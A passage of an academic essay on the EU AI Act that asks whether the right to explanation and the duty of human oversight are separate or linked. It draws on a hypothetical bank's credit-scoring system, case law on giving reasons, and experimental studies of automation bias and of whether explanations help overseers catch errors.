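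Suspending the system does not help the 96 people who have already received refusals. An explanation would help, because a pensioner who learns that the bank recorded no income can contest the decision. But nobody could tell from a single letter that refusals had doubled. For the applicant on parental leave, only an explanation is likely to reveal the mistake if just a handful of applicants have taken such leave, because their refusals barely affect the overall rate.

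Monitoring by totals is generally weak for small groups. If only 25 people over 60 applied each week, the bank would expect three refusals, but by chance alone it would see six or more in about one week in fourteen. A team that suspended the system whenever refusals doubled would therefore do so several times a year when nothing was wrong. If the team waited for stronger evidence, a real fault could continue for weeks.

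The team also has to know which group each applicant belongs to. Age is simple, but the GDPR restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnic origin. Article 4a, which the 2026 amendment added to the AI Act, allows such use where it is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) emphasises that this permission now extends to systems that are not high-risk. For our bank, the more important change is that it also covers deployers of high-risk systems, who can now check for bias themselves and not rely only on the provider. The article expressly does not require them to check, so a bank that chooses not to may never notice that its refusals of applicants from an ethnic minority have doubled.

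### Oversight and fair outcomes

Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, link human oversight more to fairness than to understanding. They observe that the EU's ethics guidelines connected oversight with human autonomy, meaning self-determination, whereas Article 14 is about reducing risks, including those to fundamental rights. They infer that overseers are meant to counteract bias, since those rights include freedom from discrimination.

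They distinguish fairness between groups, which requires proportionally similar outcomes, from fairness between individuals, which requires similar predictions for people with the same attributes. Overseers can test for both without explanations, by comparing refusal rates between groups and by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in, say, the applicant's sex. But neither test shows what is unlawful, and Article 14 does not specify how large a difference between groups should lead an overseer to act.

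Corrêa and colleagues also value oversight because people can show empathy. They describe a teacher who talks to a student with poor marks and learns that the student has a learning disability or cares for siblings. The teacher needs to understand the student's circumstances, which an explanation of the grading system would not reveal.

Accountability, their third link between oversight and fairness, is harder to separate from explanation. They understand it as the responsibility to justify decisions and answer for their effects. A bank that does not know why it refused someone will struggle to do either. Their work therefore supports the separate-safeguards view on discrimination and empathy but not on accountability.

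They conclude that the Act only partly supports these aims. They criticise how it divides oversight duties between provider and deployer, and find no rules on how organisations should arrange oversight or how long it should last. They also list over-reliance on AI as a side effect of explainability and transparency, so they do not assume that more explanation always improves oversight.

### Does Article 13 link the two duties?

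One objection to the separate-safeguards view is that both duties draw on information the provider must supply under Article 13. The bank's overseers need this information to supervise the system, and its customer service staff need some of it to answer applicants. If the provider doesn't supply it, both duties are harder to fulfil.

That dependence is real in practice, but neither duty is a legal condition of the other. The bank must answer a valid request under Article 86 even if nobody has been overseeing the system, and it must assign overseers even if no applicant ever asks for an explanation.

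The wording of Article 13 supports this reading. Its first paragraph ties the required degree of transparency to the duties of providers and deployers in Section 3 of the same chapter. Those duties include the bank's duty to assign competent overseers, but not its duty to give explanations under Article 86, which is in another chapter. The legislators also dropped the reference to Article 13 from Parliament's draft of the right to explanation.

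The two duties also require less of the same information than the objection implies. An Article 86 letter has to cover the bank's 8 per cent limit and what the officer did, and the provider cannot supply either. Overseers need to know how accurate the system is for different groups. Article 13 requires the provider to report this "when appropriate", but the applicant has no express right to those figures.

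Explanations can still improve oversight after a decision has been made. BEUC warns that when decisions are opaque, consumers cannot challenge them and deployers do not face adequate scrutiny. If thirty applicants learned that the system had counted their parental leave as unemployment and complained to the bank, the dashboard team would hear about a fault that its figures never showed, provided the bank passed the complaints on. Article 86 does not require the bank to do so.

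A provider can still legally link explanation to oversight for a particular system, because the deployer must follow the instructions for use. If the software company instructs officers to read a case-level explanation before they confirm any refusal, the bank must make sure they do, so explanation becomes part of the oversight duty for that system. Another provider could meet Article 14 with group error rates, alarms and a stop button, if these were enough for its system's risks and level of autonomy.

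## The view that both serve a duty to justify decisions

Explanation and oversight can be separate legal duties and still serve one purpose. On this view, whoever exercises power over people owes them decisions that someone can defend and that they can contest. An explanation gives an applicant grounds for an objection, and oversight supplies a person who can answer it and change the result. An applicant who learns that a bank's system counted parental leave as unemployment gains little if nobody at the bank can reopen the file. An officer's power to reopen files is also of little use to applicants who don't know what to object to.

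### Explaining an output and justifying a decision

The bank could explain an output, by saying what caused it, without justifying the decision, which requires showing that it is right in law and fact. It could also justify the decision without explaining the output.

Suppose the bank tells the applicant, accurately, that nine months recorded as unemployment raised the estimate from 7 to 11 per cent. That explains the output but does not justify the refusal, because the applicant was on leave from a job during those months. Suppose instead that rent and existing repayments take up 70 per cent of the applicant's income, and the bank's rules forbid lending to anyone above 50 per cent. That would justify the refusal even if nobody could explain why the model produced 11 per cent.

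Olsen, Slosser and colleagues (2019), in *What's in the Box*, argue that public authorities owe people a justification, not a causal account. Danish law compensates parents who lose earnings by caring at home for a seriously ill child. A parent whose claim fails needs to know the legal test, which facts about the illness mattered and why they did not meet the test. Nobody expects the authority to describe the caseworker's brain activity, and Olsen and colleagues think the parameters of an algorithm are just as irrelevant. They would hold automated decisions to the standard that already applies to human ones, and allow opaque systems that meet it.

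The comparison with neurons is a good argument against demanding a model's full mathematics, but a weaker one against asking which facts most influenced the output. People ask caseworkers whether they relied on a particular medical report, and expect a true answer.

### The duty to give reasons

EU administrative law required authorities to justify their decisions long before they used AI. Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union and Article 41(2)(c) of the Charter of Fundamental Rights set out this duty. Authorities must give their reasons without being asked, whereas under Article 86 of the AI Act the affected person has to request an explanation. The CJEU held in *Elf Aquitaine* that the reasons must enable a court to review whether the decision is lawful, and must let the person concerned work out whether it may contain an error and challenge it.

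Article 41 also gives people a right to be heard before an authority takes a measure against them. Fink and Gentile (2023) point out in *Article 41* that the authority must consider what the person said and reflect it in the statement of reasons. The authority must therefore respond to the person as well as explain its own reasoning.

Melanie Fink described two ways in which AI can undermine this duty in *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act and Access to Justice* (2021). If the system is opaque, officials may be unable to give reasons for following it. If officials suffer from automation bias, they may give a reason that amounts to "because the machine said so". Fink and Gentile apply this to an officer who refuses a traveller entry to the EU because an AI system has labelled the traveller a security risk. If the officer cannot find out what led to the label, the label is the only reason they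 can give, and Fink and Gentile conclude that such a justification falls short of Article 41.

In that case the officer cannot justify the decision without an explanation, because the label is the only ground for it. For the borrower whose rent is too high, the officer has a ground that does not depend on the score. Whether a decision-maker needs to explain an output therefore depends on how much of the justification depends on that output. The bank's 8 per cent limit makes the score the ground for refusal, so the bank has to be able to defend the score.

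Fink and Finck (2022), in *Reasoned A(I)dministration*, asked whether the duty to give reasons still works when EU bodies rely on AI. They found the duty a useful starting point that leaves several matters unclear. They thought that neither EU data protection law nor the draft AI Act filled the gaps. Fink had wanted legislators to say how detailed the reasons must be and what that requires of a system's design, but Article 86 of the final Act does not settle this.

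In *Evolving AI-based Automation*, Galetta and Hofmann (2023) consider detailed reasons necessary for any kind of human review. The reasons they emphasise concern the information and data behind the decision. A reviewer can often check these without understanding the model, as with the misrecorded parental leave, so their view does not necessarily mean that oversight requires an explanation of the model.

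The duty to give reasons binds public authorities, which limits its relevance to the loan example. Article 41 applies to EU bodies, and a general principle of EU law imposes a similar duty on national authorities when they act within the scope of EU law. Fink and Gentile ask whether the right, or the values behind it, could extend to private companies that exercise something like public power, but leave the question open.

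### Informed self-advocacy

In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh offers an argument that also covers private companies. It bases the right on people's interest in "informed self-advocacy", which consists of the abilities to put their interests to those who make the rules, to plan their lives so that they can meet the rules, and to hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. These abilities matter most in institutions that have authority over people and that people cannot reasonably avoid. A bank can be such an institution where people need credit to carry out their plans.

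Vredenburgh distinguishes the motives behind a decision, its causes and the reasons that count in its favour. Accountability usually requires the reasons in its favour, which are its justification. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skilled jobs in the United States that involved personality tests. Every employer rejected him. A friend told him he had scored "red", but he learned nothing more. His father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Someone without such a father would probably not have known there was anything to complain about. Vredenburgh concludes that people need to be told why an employer considers a test relevant to the job, so that they can judge whether it is relevant.

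Knowing the general rule behind a decision can be enough to show that the decision was wrong. An Australian government algorithm checked for welfare fraud by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and nothing in the other six would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the fortnights when they had rightly claimed benefits. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could show that their debt notices were wrong without an explanation of their individual cases, because the method was simple and they knew their own earnings.

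Vredenburgh accepts that most people could not use such information on their own, and wants institutions to give them free access to experts and advocates. The paper also connects explanation to human review. People who learn why an authority denied them benefits still need an appeals process to overturn the decision, and they need the explanation to tell whether they should appeal.

In *No right to an explanation* (2025), Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg reply that a general right to explanation is often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly targeted, although explanations sometimes serve important purposes. This objection applies less to Vredenburgh's version than to most, because hers excludes low-stakes decisions and requires high-level descriptions of the rules rather than a personalised account of each decision.

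### A person who can answer

In *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems*, Lazcoz and de Hert (2022) trace the other half of the argument to the 1995 Data Protection Directive. In 1992, while the directive was still a proposal, the European Commission warned that software can seem objective and incontrovertible, so a human decision-maker might give it too much weight and thereby abdicate responsibility.

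Lazcoz and de Hert find two reasons for human intervention in this warning. Human intervention protects affected people from losing influence over decisions about them, so they regard the right to it in Article 22(3) of the GDPR as a means to the right to contest. It also protects organisations from losing control of their own decisions. They think the second reason matters more, because intervention on request has a weakness that Reuben Binns identified. Only people with a grievance ask for it, and those with time and money are more likely to succeed. It can therefore correct a bank's refusal of a creditworthy applicant, but not a loan that the bank should not have granted, because nobody would contest that loan.

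They therefore want organisations to prove that human intervention works, using the impact assessments that the GDPR already requires for risky processing. In their view, intervention is meaningful if the organisation can show that the people assigned to it contribute to lawful, fair and accurate processing. For the bank, this would mean recording how often officers depart from the score and whether they are right to do so.

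Marco Almada's *Human intervention in automated decision-making* (2019) treats contestation as a matter of system design. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) quotes Almada's "bare minimum" for a system contestable by design, which is that users and third parties can effectively seek human intervention in a given decision. The bank's software might, for instance, have a dispute function that sends an officer the objection and the data the model used, and lets the officer correct the data and rerun the model.

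Sarra (2020), in *Put Dialectics into the Machine*, places the right to contest above the other safeguards in Article 22(3) and argues that it cannot be reduced to human intervention. For example, an officer who rereads the file and writes "refusal confirmed" has intervened but has not answered the applicant's point about parental leave.

Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, propose an individual right to contest for the United States, where recent proposals had concentrated on regulating whole systems in advance. They classify ways of contesting along two axes, one from precise rules to open standards and the other from procedure to substantive rights. Requiring the bank to reply within thirty days would be a procedural rule, while requiring it to hear the applicant fairly would be a procedural standard. A law could also create a substantive right, such as the right to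 have any refusal based on false data withdrawn. The GDPR's right to contest leaves most of these choices open, although the CJEU relied on it in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* to decide what an explanation must achieve.

In *The AI Act's Right to Explanation*, an article for MediaLaws, Simona Demkova tries to join the existing provisions and calls for an "integrated remedy". Demkova gives the example of an immigration officer who uses ETIAS, the EU's system for authorising travel by visa-exempt visitors. The officer might tell a refused traveller that a search in ETIAS led to the refusal and that someone checked the output manually. Demkova thinks this explanation would probably satisfy Article 86 read alone, but would give the traveller no grounds for challenging the refusal. The officer also could not find out alone whether the output resulted from discriminatory profiling.

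Demkova therefore reads Article 86 together with the duty to give reasons and the duty of care, which requires authorities to base decisions on full and adequate information. The officer would have to ask the provider how the system had contributed to the refusal, and pass on enough for the traveller to prepare a defence and for a court to review the refusal. Demkova also considers effective oversight impossible unless deployers can consult developers, so the same inquiry would serve both explanation and oversight. The proposal is persuasive for public authorities, but it helps the bank's applicant less because the duties it adds to Article 86 do not bind a private lender.

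### Stricter demands on overseers and explanations

Article 14 of the AI Act does not require overseers, such as the dashboard team, to hear from affected people. If the purpose of oversight is to justify decisions, someone must also be available after the refusal to consider what the applicant says, form their own view and give reasons for it. That person needs the authority to change the result, which the dashboard team may not have in individual cases.

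An Australian judgment shows how demanding this can be. *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (Pasquale, 2025) discusses *Tickner v Chapman*, a dispute over a proposed development on land that First Nations women considered sacred. The minister had a statutory duty to consider the representations people made, but relied on a summary. The court held that this was not enough, because a minister who reads only a summary is considering someone else's view of the representations. An officer who reads only the score and the system's list of main factors would fail such a test. Pasquale allows for simpler treatment of minor cases, such as fining a driver filmed running a red light.

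An explanation would also have to contain more than Article 86 requires. The "main elements of the decision" might include the applicant's nine months of unemployment. To justify the decision, the bank would have to add why it treats such a period as a sign of risk, why that reason applies to this applicant and how it dealt with any objection. Fink suggests that authorities should have to say how they considered other available information or alternative outcomes. Writing this down might reveal the mistake, since an officer would struggle to say why leave from a job the applicant still holds makes default more likely.

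### Good reasons for an output that arose otherwise

However, the officer might write a convincing justification that has little to do with why the bank refused. Suppose the model marks the applicant down mainly for living in a certain district. The officer sees a red flag, looks through the file for a reason and finds a card balance of €6,000. The letter cites the balance, which is accurate and relevant. The applicant then disputes the balance and never learns that the district mattered.

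Generative AI makes such reasons easy to produce. Pasquale describes a plan by Nevada's employment department to have an AI system draft rulings on unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and other evidence, which would cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. Under the plan, a human referee reviews each draft and signs it if they agree. If they disagree, they have to revise it, and the department then investigates the discrepancy. Agreeing is therefore much easier than disagreeing. Pasquale concedes that it may be very difficult to tell afterwards whether an official considered the losing side's arguments or left a machine to refute them.

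Lazcoz and de Hert cite Ida Koivisto's related warning about a "truth-legitimacy trade-off". As more people mediate between an opaque system and the public, the system's decisions may appear more legitimate, but the public may learn less about how it works.

Defenders of the justification view can reply that courts review reasons, not motives. Judges and officials have always been able to decide on a hunch and find the legal grounds later. If the grounds are true and legally sufficient, the decision is correct however it was reached, and if they are not, the person can have it overturned. Olsen and colleagues take this argument furthest with their "administrative Turing test", in which a human and an algorithm each draft a decision in the same case and a senior official chooses the more convincing draft without knowing which one wrote it.

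This reply is strong where the law allows only one answer. If a child's illness does not meet the statutory test, the parent has no claim, whatever first led the authority to that conclusion. The reply is much weaker where the decision-maker has discretion, because the same facts can then support either result and a hidden influence can determine which one the person gets.

Suppose a lender has 200 borderline applicants, 100 from each of two districts, whose debts would justify either granting or refusing a loan. The model scores the first district as riskier, and the officers follow it, refusing 60 applicants there but only 30 in the second. All 90 refusal letters truthfully cite the applicant's debts, and a court reviewing the refusals one at a time might find nothing wrong with any of them. Yet the approval rates are 40 and 70 per cent, so applicants in the first district succeed only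 57 per cent as often. If most of them belong to an ethnic minority, this is evidence of discrimination. In hiring, as Vredenburgh notes, the US equal employment agency suspects discrimination when a protected group's selection rate is 80 per cent or less of the highest group's.

EU courts sometimes look beyond the reasons an authority states. Under Article 263 of the Treaty, they can annul an act for misuse of powers, meaning that the authority pursued a purpose other than the one it gave. But this ground applies more readily to an official who conceals an aim than to an officer who sincerely believes that the card balance decided the case.

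A faithful case-level explanation could reveal the district's influence. Tech Policy Press, in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking in Europe's GDPR*, argues that explanations generated after the fact for opaque models are too unreliable to identify or overturn unfair decisions, and that a right to explanation is therefore feasible only with interpretable models. Even a faithful explanation might mention only a postcode, without showing that it stood in for ethnic origin.

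Vredenburgh accepts that discrimination is hard to detect in a single case, and would require decision-makers to justify their procedure once a troubling statistical pattern appears. The free experts Vredenburgh proposes could find such patterns by collecting complaints from many people. In *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, Kaminski and Malgieri similarly call for group rights to contest AI systems. With such a right, the 60 refused applicants could demand that the bank justify using the district, a factor that none of them could have discovered from their own letter.

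## The view that explanations do not make oversight effective, and the experiments that test it

A right to demand reasons protects people only if somebody can use the reasons, and an officer's power to reopen files helps only if the officer can identify the wrong decisions. Sceptics argue that most affected people can do little with an explanation, that overseers are bad at telling right outputs from wrong ones, and that explanations sometimes make overseers worse at it. Experiments can test much of this argument.

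### The sceptics' case

In *Slave to the Algorithm?*, Edwards and Veale warned that the search for a right to explanation could produce a "transparency fallacy", similar to the problem with online consent. People click "I agree" on privacy policies that they have not read and could not negotiate, and the click then legitimises whatever the company does with their data. Edwards and Veale expected explanations to offer similarly little protection, because most people lack the time, money and expertise to use them. Their follow-up, *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2017), calls the outcome "an illusion of remedy".

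Edwards and Veale also worried that a program that explains an opaque model by approximating it leaves out unusual cases. But people with unusual data are probably the most likely to get a result that looks wrong to them, and so to ask for an explanation. The applicant with nine months of parental leave may be one of them. Edwards and Veale admitted that nobody had studied whether explanations fail these people most.

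*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) makes a similar case about overseers. Green collected 41 laws and policy documents from around the world that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

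Green thinks the oversight policies all rest on the untested assumption that people can do what the policies ask. Police in London judged face-recognition matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. Judges in the United States erred in the other direction, frequently overriding a risk tool's advice to release defendants and often treating Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Green reads the research as showing that explanations do not solve the problem. In some studies they increased people's trust in wrong recommendations, and in one they did so even though they had no basis in how the algorithm worked. Green also mentions a contrary result from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who screened reports of child neglect overrode many of their algorithm's errors.

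Overseers who can't catch errors may still take the blame for them. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compared the operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. The operator protects the technology and its makers by absorbing responsibility for events that the operator barely controlled. Green gives the example of Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a face-recognition match that was clearly wrong. The suppliers and the police chief both blamed the people who had used the match, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Our bank could likewise answer complaints about parental leave by saying that a trained officer had confirmed every refusal.

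Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, object to the phrase "human in the loop". It makes sense for a remotely controlled robot, whose sensors send information to a person who sends instructions back, but a credit decision has no such loop. They compare loose use of the phrase to greenwashing, and want people who hear it to ask what effect the human has on decisions and what evidence there is for that effect. They add that legislation can encourage loose use. The EU's AI Liability Directive, which the Commission has withdrawn, would have excluded systems in which a human played a role, so companies had a reason to claim that one did.

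Article 14(4)(b) of the AI Act acknowledges that overseers may trust a machine too much, a tendency known as automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe it is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They think placing the duty on the provider is wrong, or at least insufficient. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but automation bias also depends on tiredness, workload and the working environment, which are the responsibility of a deployer such as a bank. They therefore read Article 26 as giving deployers a similar duty. They also argue that a warning in the manual is not enough, because Article 14 requires effective oversight.

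Their other worry is that a provider anxious to comply could design a system that encourages officers to doubt it too often, and that some of the harm would fall on applicants. They also point to a gap in Article 6(3), which lets providers exempt some systems that merely support a human assessment. If people tend to follow such a system anyway, it may be doing more than supporting them, but Article 14's protection of overseers against automation bias does not apply.

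### What the sceptics would put in place

Green proposes that institutions should have to show that an algorithm is justified before they adopt it, instead of relying on an official to catch its mistakes afterwards. Green does not conclude that algorithms should run unsupervised, and would ban some uses outright, such as face recognition by the police. For other uses, the algorithm's role would depend on how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, as measured by its performance in rigorous tests and its openness to inspection.

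| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Humans decide, with help from the algorithm only where research shows a benefit | Humans decide alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides, wholly or mainly | Humans decide, with help from the algorithm only where research shows a benefit |

An agency that wanted people to work with an algorithm would have to show by experiment that the combination improves decisions. It would publish its reasons, and the public or an elected body would have to approve them. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology, which city departments may use only with the city council's approval.

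This would be hard to apply to our bank, which has no council. A financial supervisor could demand the same evidence, but it would lack the democratic mandate that Green considers essential.

Johann Laux's *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023) borrows from constitutional design, which assumes that officials may be incompetent or biased and has others check them. Laux proposes six principles for overseers: justification, periodical mandates, collective decisions, limited competence, accountability before the courts, and transparency. At the bank, this might mean that two officers decide each disputed case, nobody stays on the oversight team indefinitely, and outside auditors can read the officers' reasons.

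Edwards and Veale prefer tools that do not depend on one applicant's persistence. They list impact assessments, certification and privacy by design, and in *Enslaving the Algorithm* they add judicial review, repositories of models and agencies that act on users' behalf.

All of these remedies require somebody to understand the system. Green's test of trustworthiness requires access to the source code and training data. So the sceptics mostly want to give system-level explanations to auditors, who have time and training, and expect little from case-level explanations on an officer's screen. Their position is compatible with the weak version of the claim that oversight requires explanation.

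### Counting errors

Whether an overseer is effective depends on what one counts. Suppose that a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. The overseer removes an error by catching a wrong output and adds one by overturning a right output, so:

errors remaining = 100 − wrong outputs caught + right outputs overturned

| | Wrong outputs caught | Right outputs overturned | Errors remaining |
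|---|---|---|---|
| No overseer | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Overseer without explanations | 50 | 45 | 95 |
| Explanations make the overseer more trusting | 35 | 18 | 83 |
| Explanations help the overseer tell right from wrong | 70 | 45 | 75 |

The trusting overseer catches fewer faults than the overseer without explanations, 35 against 50, but leaves fewer errors overall because trust also prevents bad overrides. A bank that measured only total errors would conclude that explanations had improved its oversight, while a regulator worried about automation bias would conclude from the same data that they had damaged it. Measuring the share of overrides that were justified would not resolve the disagreement, because the trusting overseer also scores highest on that measure, at 66 per cent.

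Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, separates skill from caution. Its measure of skill is

d′ = z(share of wrong outputs caught) − z(share of right outputs overturned)

where z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a normal curve. The overseer without explanations catches 50 per cent and overturns 5 per cent, which gives a d′ of 1.64. For the trusting overseer, with 35 and 2 per cent, it is 1.67. These two are about equally good at telling right from wrong, and the trusting one simply intervenes less. Only the explanations in the last row improve skill, to a d′ of 2.17. As *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends for tests of people who work with AI, one has to measure both the errors they catch and the correct output they leave alone.

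The total also counts all errors as equally bad. If a missed fault does more than 1.8 times as much harm as a wrongly overturned output, the trusting overseer's errors do more harm overall than those of the overseer without explanations. Article 14 aims to reduce risks, which suggests weighting errors by their harm, but it does not specify the weights. It mentions automation bias but no other biases, and Laux and Ruschemeier infer from this that the legislators were more concerned about overseers wrongly following a machine than wrongly rejecting it.

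An overseer's value also falls as the system improves. Suppose only 20 of the 1,000 outputs are wrong, and the overseer without explanations still catches half the wrong outputs and overturns 5 per cent of the right ones. The overseer removes 10 errors and adds 49, so the bank ends up with 59 errors instead of the 20 it would have had without an overseer.

### Professionals who oversaw biased systems

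*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports the largest experiment on oversight in the EU, from the Commission's Joint Research Centre. The researchers recruited 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to.

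The applicants came from a group of 528 members of the public who had earlier completed two tasks. They added up numbers for five minutes, to represent work, and decided how much of an investment's proceeds to return to a lender, to represent repaying a loan. Gaudeul and colleagues trained models to predict who would do well. Their "generic" models used gender and nationality, while their "fair" models left both out. Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a fair model and 477 from a generic one.

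The advice came with case-level explanations that graded each of an applicant's characteristics. A participant with the generic system might see that one applicant was graded "+ +" for being male and the other "− −" for being female. The researchers also told participants beforehand that relying on this system could lead them to discriminate.

Participants were no less likely to follow the generic system than the fair one. Those who decided alone somewhat favoured women, those using the fair system showed no gender preference, and those using the generic system favoured men. The generic system also led participants to discriminate against Italian applicants, and the fair system did not remove nationality bias.

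This result is evidence against the view that an explanation is enough for effective oversight. Baum and colleagues thought Herbert might have recognised discrimination if the system had shown him its reasons, and the reasons in this experiment were about as plain as they could be. But both groups with AI saw explanations, so the experiment can't show whether participants would have discriminated more without them. It is therefore clearer evidence against relying on overseers than against explanations.

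Simple automation bias does not explain the result either. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people distrusted the advice and tended to override it to suit their own preferences. Most would have earned significantly more by always following it. Their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had performed, not on fairness, so the experiment gave them little of what Sterz and colleagues call fitting intentions. The same may be true of many real jobs. In interviews with 13 participants afterwards, people saw themselves as representing their employer, were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the system.

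The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Joint Research Centre's own summary, accordingly recommends rules on when to override, continuous monitoring of outcomes, and giving decision-makers data about their own performance and possible biases. These recommendations are consistent with the sceptics' view.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) reports a clinical experiment that did isolate the effect of explanations. The researchers asked 457 hospital clinicians in the United States to diagnose the causes of acute respiratory failure in written cases with chest X-rays. The clinicians saw AI predictions, some of them from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. The explanations were heat maps showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model.

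| What clinicians saw | Change from their accuracy of 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, the explanations recovered only about two of the eleven points that clinicians had lost, and that gain could be due to chance. These clinicians had the expertise and time that the strong version of the necessity view requires. A defender of that view can fairly reply that a heat map shows which parts of an image affected the model's output, but not why. But heat maps are common, and a hospital could easily cite them as its way of helping doctors interpret the system's output.

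### Explanations and evidence

Most other experiments use members of the public and tasks with known answers. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues had people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer questions from a law school admission test, with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. According to the summary in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, explanations made people accept the AI's answer more often, whether it was right or wrong. Teams that had explanations were no more accurate than teams that saw only the answer and the AI's confidence in it. The participants resemble the trusting overseer in the table, except that their extra trust brought no overall gain.

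*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports a similar pattern in fact-checking. Human raters judged claims on which the AI assistant had low confidence, and the researchers varied what the assistant showed them. Some kinds of help produced no overall gain because they helped raters a lot when the assistant's verdict was right but hurt them when it was wrong. Only showing the evidence the assistant had found, beside the search results and without its verdict, helped when the assistant was right without hurting when it was wrong. Where the assistant was wrong, accuracy with and without this evidence differed by 2.5 percentage points, which was not significant. The researchers caution that the evidence may have been sound even when the assistant drew the wrong conclusion from it.

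The equivalent for the bank would be to show the officer the system's data on the applicant and where it came from, but not the 11 per cent. The result supports Sterz and colleagues' point about the value of seeing a system's input, and the case for separating oversight from explanation.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, a study from May 2026, looked at 122 hard questions that a system had passed to humans because it was unsure. The AI's answer was right on 46 and wrong on 76. One form of help, which showed people the model's outputs directly, made them much more accurate on the 46 but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy on the 76, where they adopted the AI's wrong answer more often than not. This is a problem for schemes that reserve human judgement for doubtful cases, such as the conformal prediction that Sterz and colleagues describe. If the officer sees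 the doubtful score first, the human check may add little in the cases the bank keeps an officer to handle.

The kind of explanation matters too. According to *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026), Chen and colleagues tested non-experts on tabular data and on text, giving them either no AI advice, advice with the most influential features marked, or advice with similar past examples. Only the examples improved overall performance. On the tabular data, which more closely resembles a loan file, people who saw the influential features did worse than people with no AI. Many banks would probably list influential features in a letter under Article 86.

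The broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis, or statistical summary of many studies, in which Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than humans alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the human or the AI. Wilson and colleagues point to two further results. Combining humans and AI led to losses in tasks where people had to decide something and gains in tasks where they had to create something. It also led to losses when the AI was better than the human and gains when the human was better, as one would expect from the arithmetic of the improving system. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between experiments that gave people explanations and those that did not.

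The average supports the sceptics, but "better than the best of the two" is a demanding standard that Article 14 does not set. Article 14 aims to reduce risks, so a bank might reasonably accept a few more errors overall if its officers prevented the most harmful ones. Few experiments weigh errors by the harm they cause.

### Designs that make checking cheaper

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues argued that people accept wrong advice partly because checking it takes effort. In five studies, they had 731 participants solve mazes with an AI's help and varied the effort involved. Explanations made little difference when the maze was easy, since people could solve it themselves. When the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer easy to check, people accepted fewer wrong answers. Paying participants more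 for correct answers also reduced over-reliance.

This is the best experimental support for the view that explanations improve oversight, and it gives a reason why other studies found no benefit. Anyone can see at once whether a highlighted route through a maze runs into a wall. An officer who is told that unemployment contributed 4 points to a credit score cannot check whether that is right, because the officer does not know how much it should contribute. The officer could check a statement such as "Unemployed from March to November 2025, according to the applicant's bank statements".

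Other researchers have tried to make people think before they see the advice. Buçinca and colleagues, in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), asked 199 people to replace an ingredient in a meal to reduce the meal's carbohydrates. Some participants had to choose before the AI showed its suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others had to click to see it. These "cognitive forcing" designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing the suggestion and an explanation. Green, who is otherwise pessimistic, considers these designs promising. The earlier calculation about Herbert likewise assumed that he had ranked April before he saw the system's ranking.

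Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. People's preferences may therefore be a poor guide to which interfaces help them. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), workshop participants who discussed what an overseer needs asked for confidence scores, accuracy figures and explanations of how the AI had reached its decision. Designers should test these features before basing an oversight interface on them.

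*Show me the evidence* (2026), another study of fact-checking, divides remedies for over-reliance into those that make people consider the evidence themselves and those that help them understand the AI. The first kind has worked better so far, but not by enough to dismiss the second. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites an experiment in which causal explanations helped people notice that an AI was unreliable. Participants were also more likely to question the AI when its visual and written explanations contradicted each other, and were especially easy to mislead when both were wrong.

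### From the laboratory to the bank

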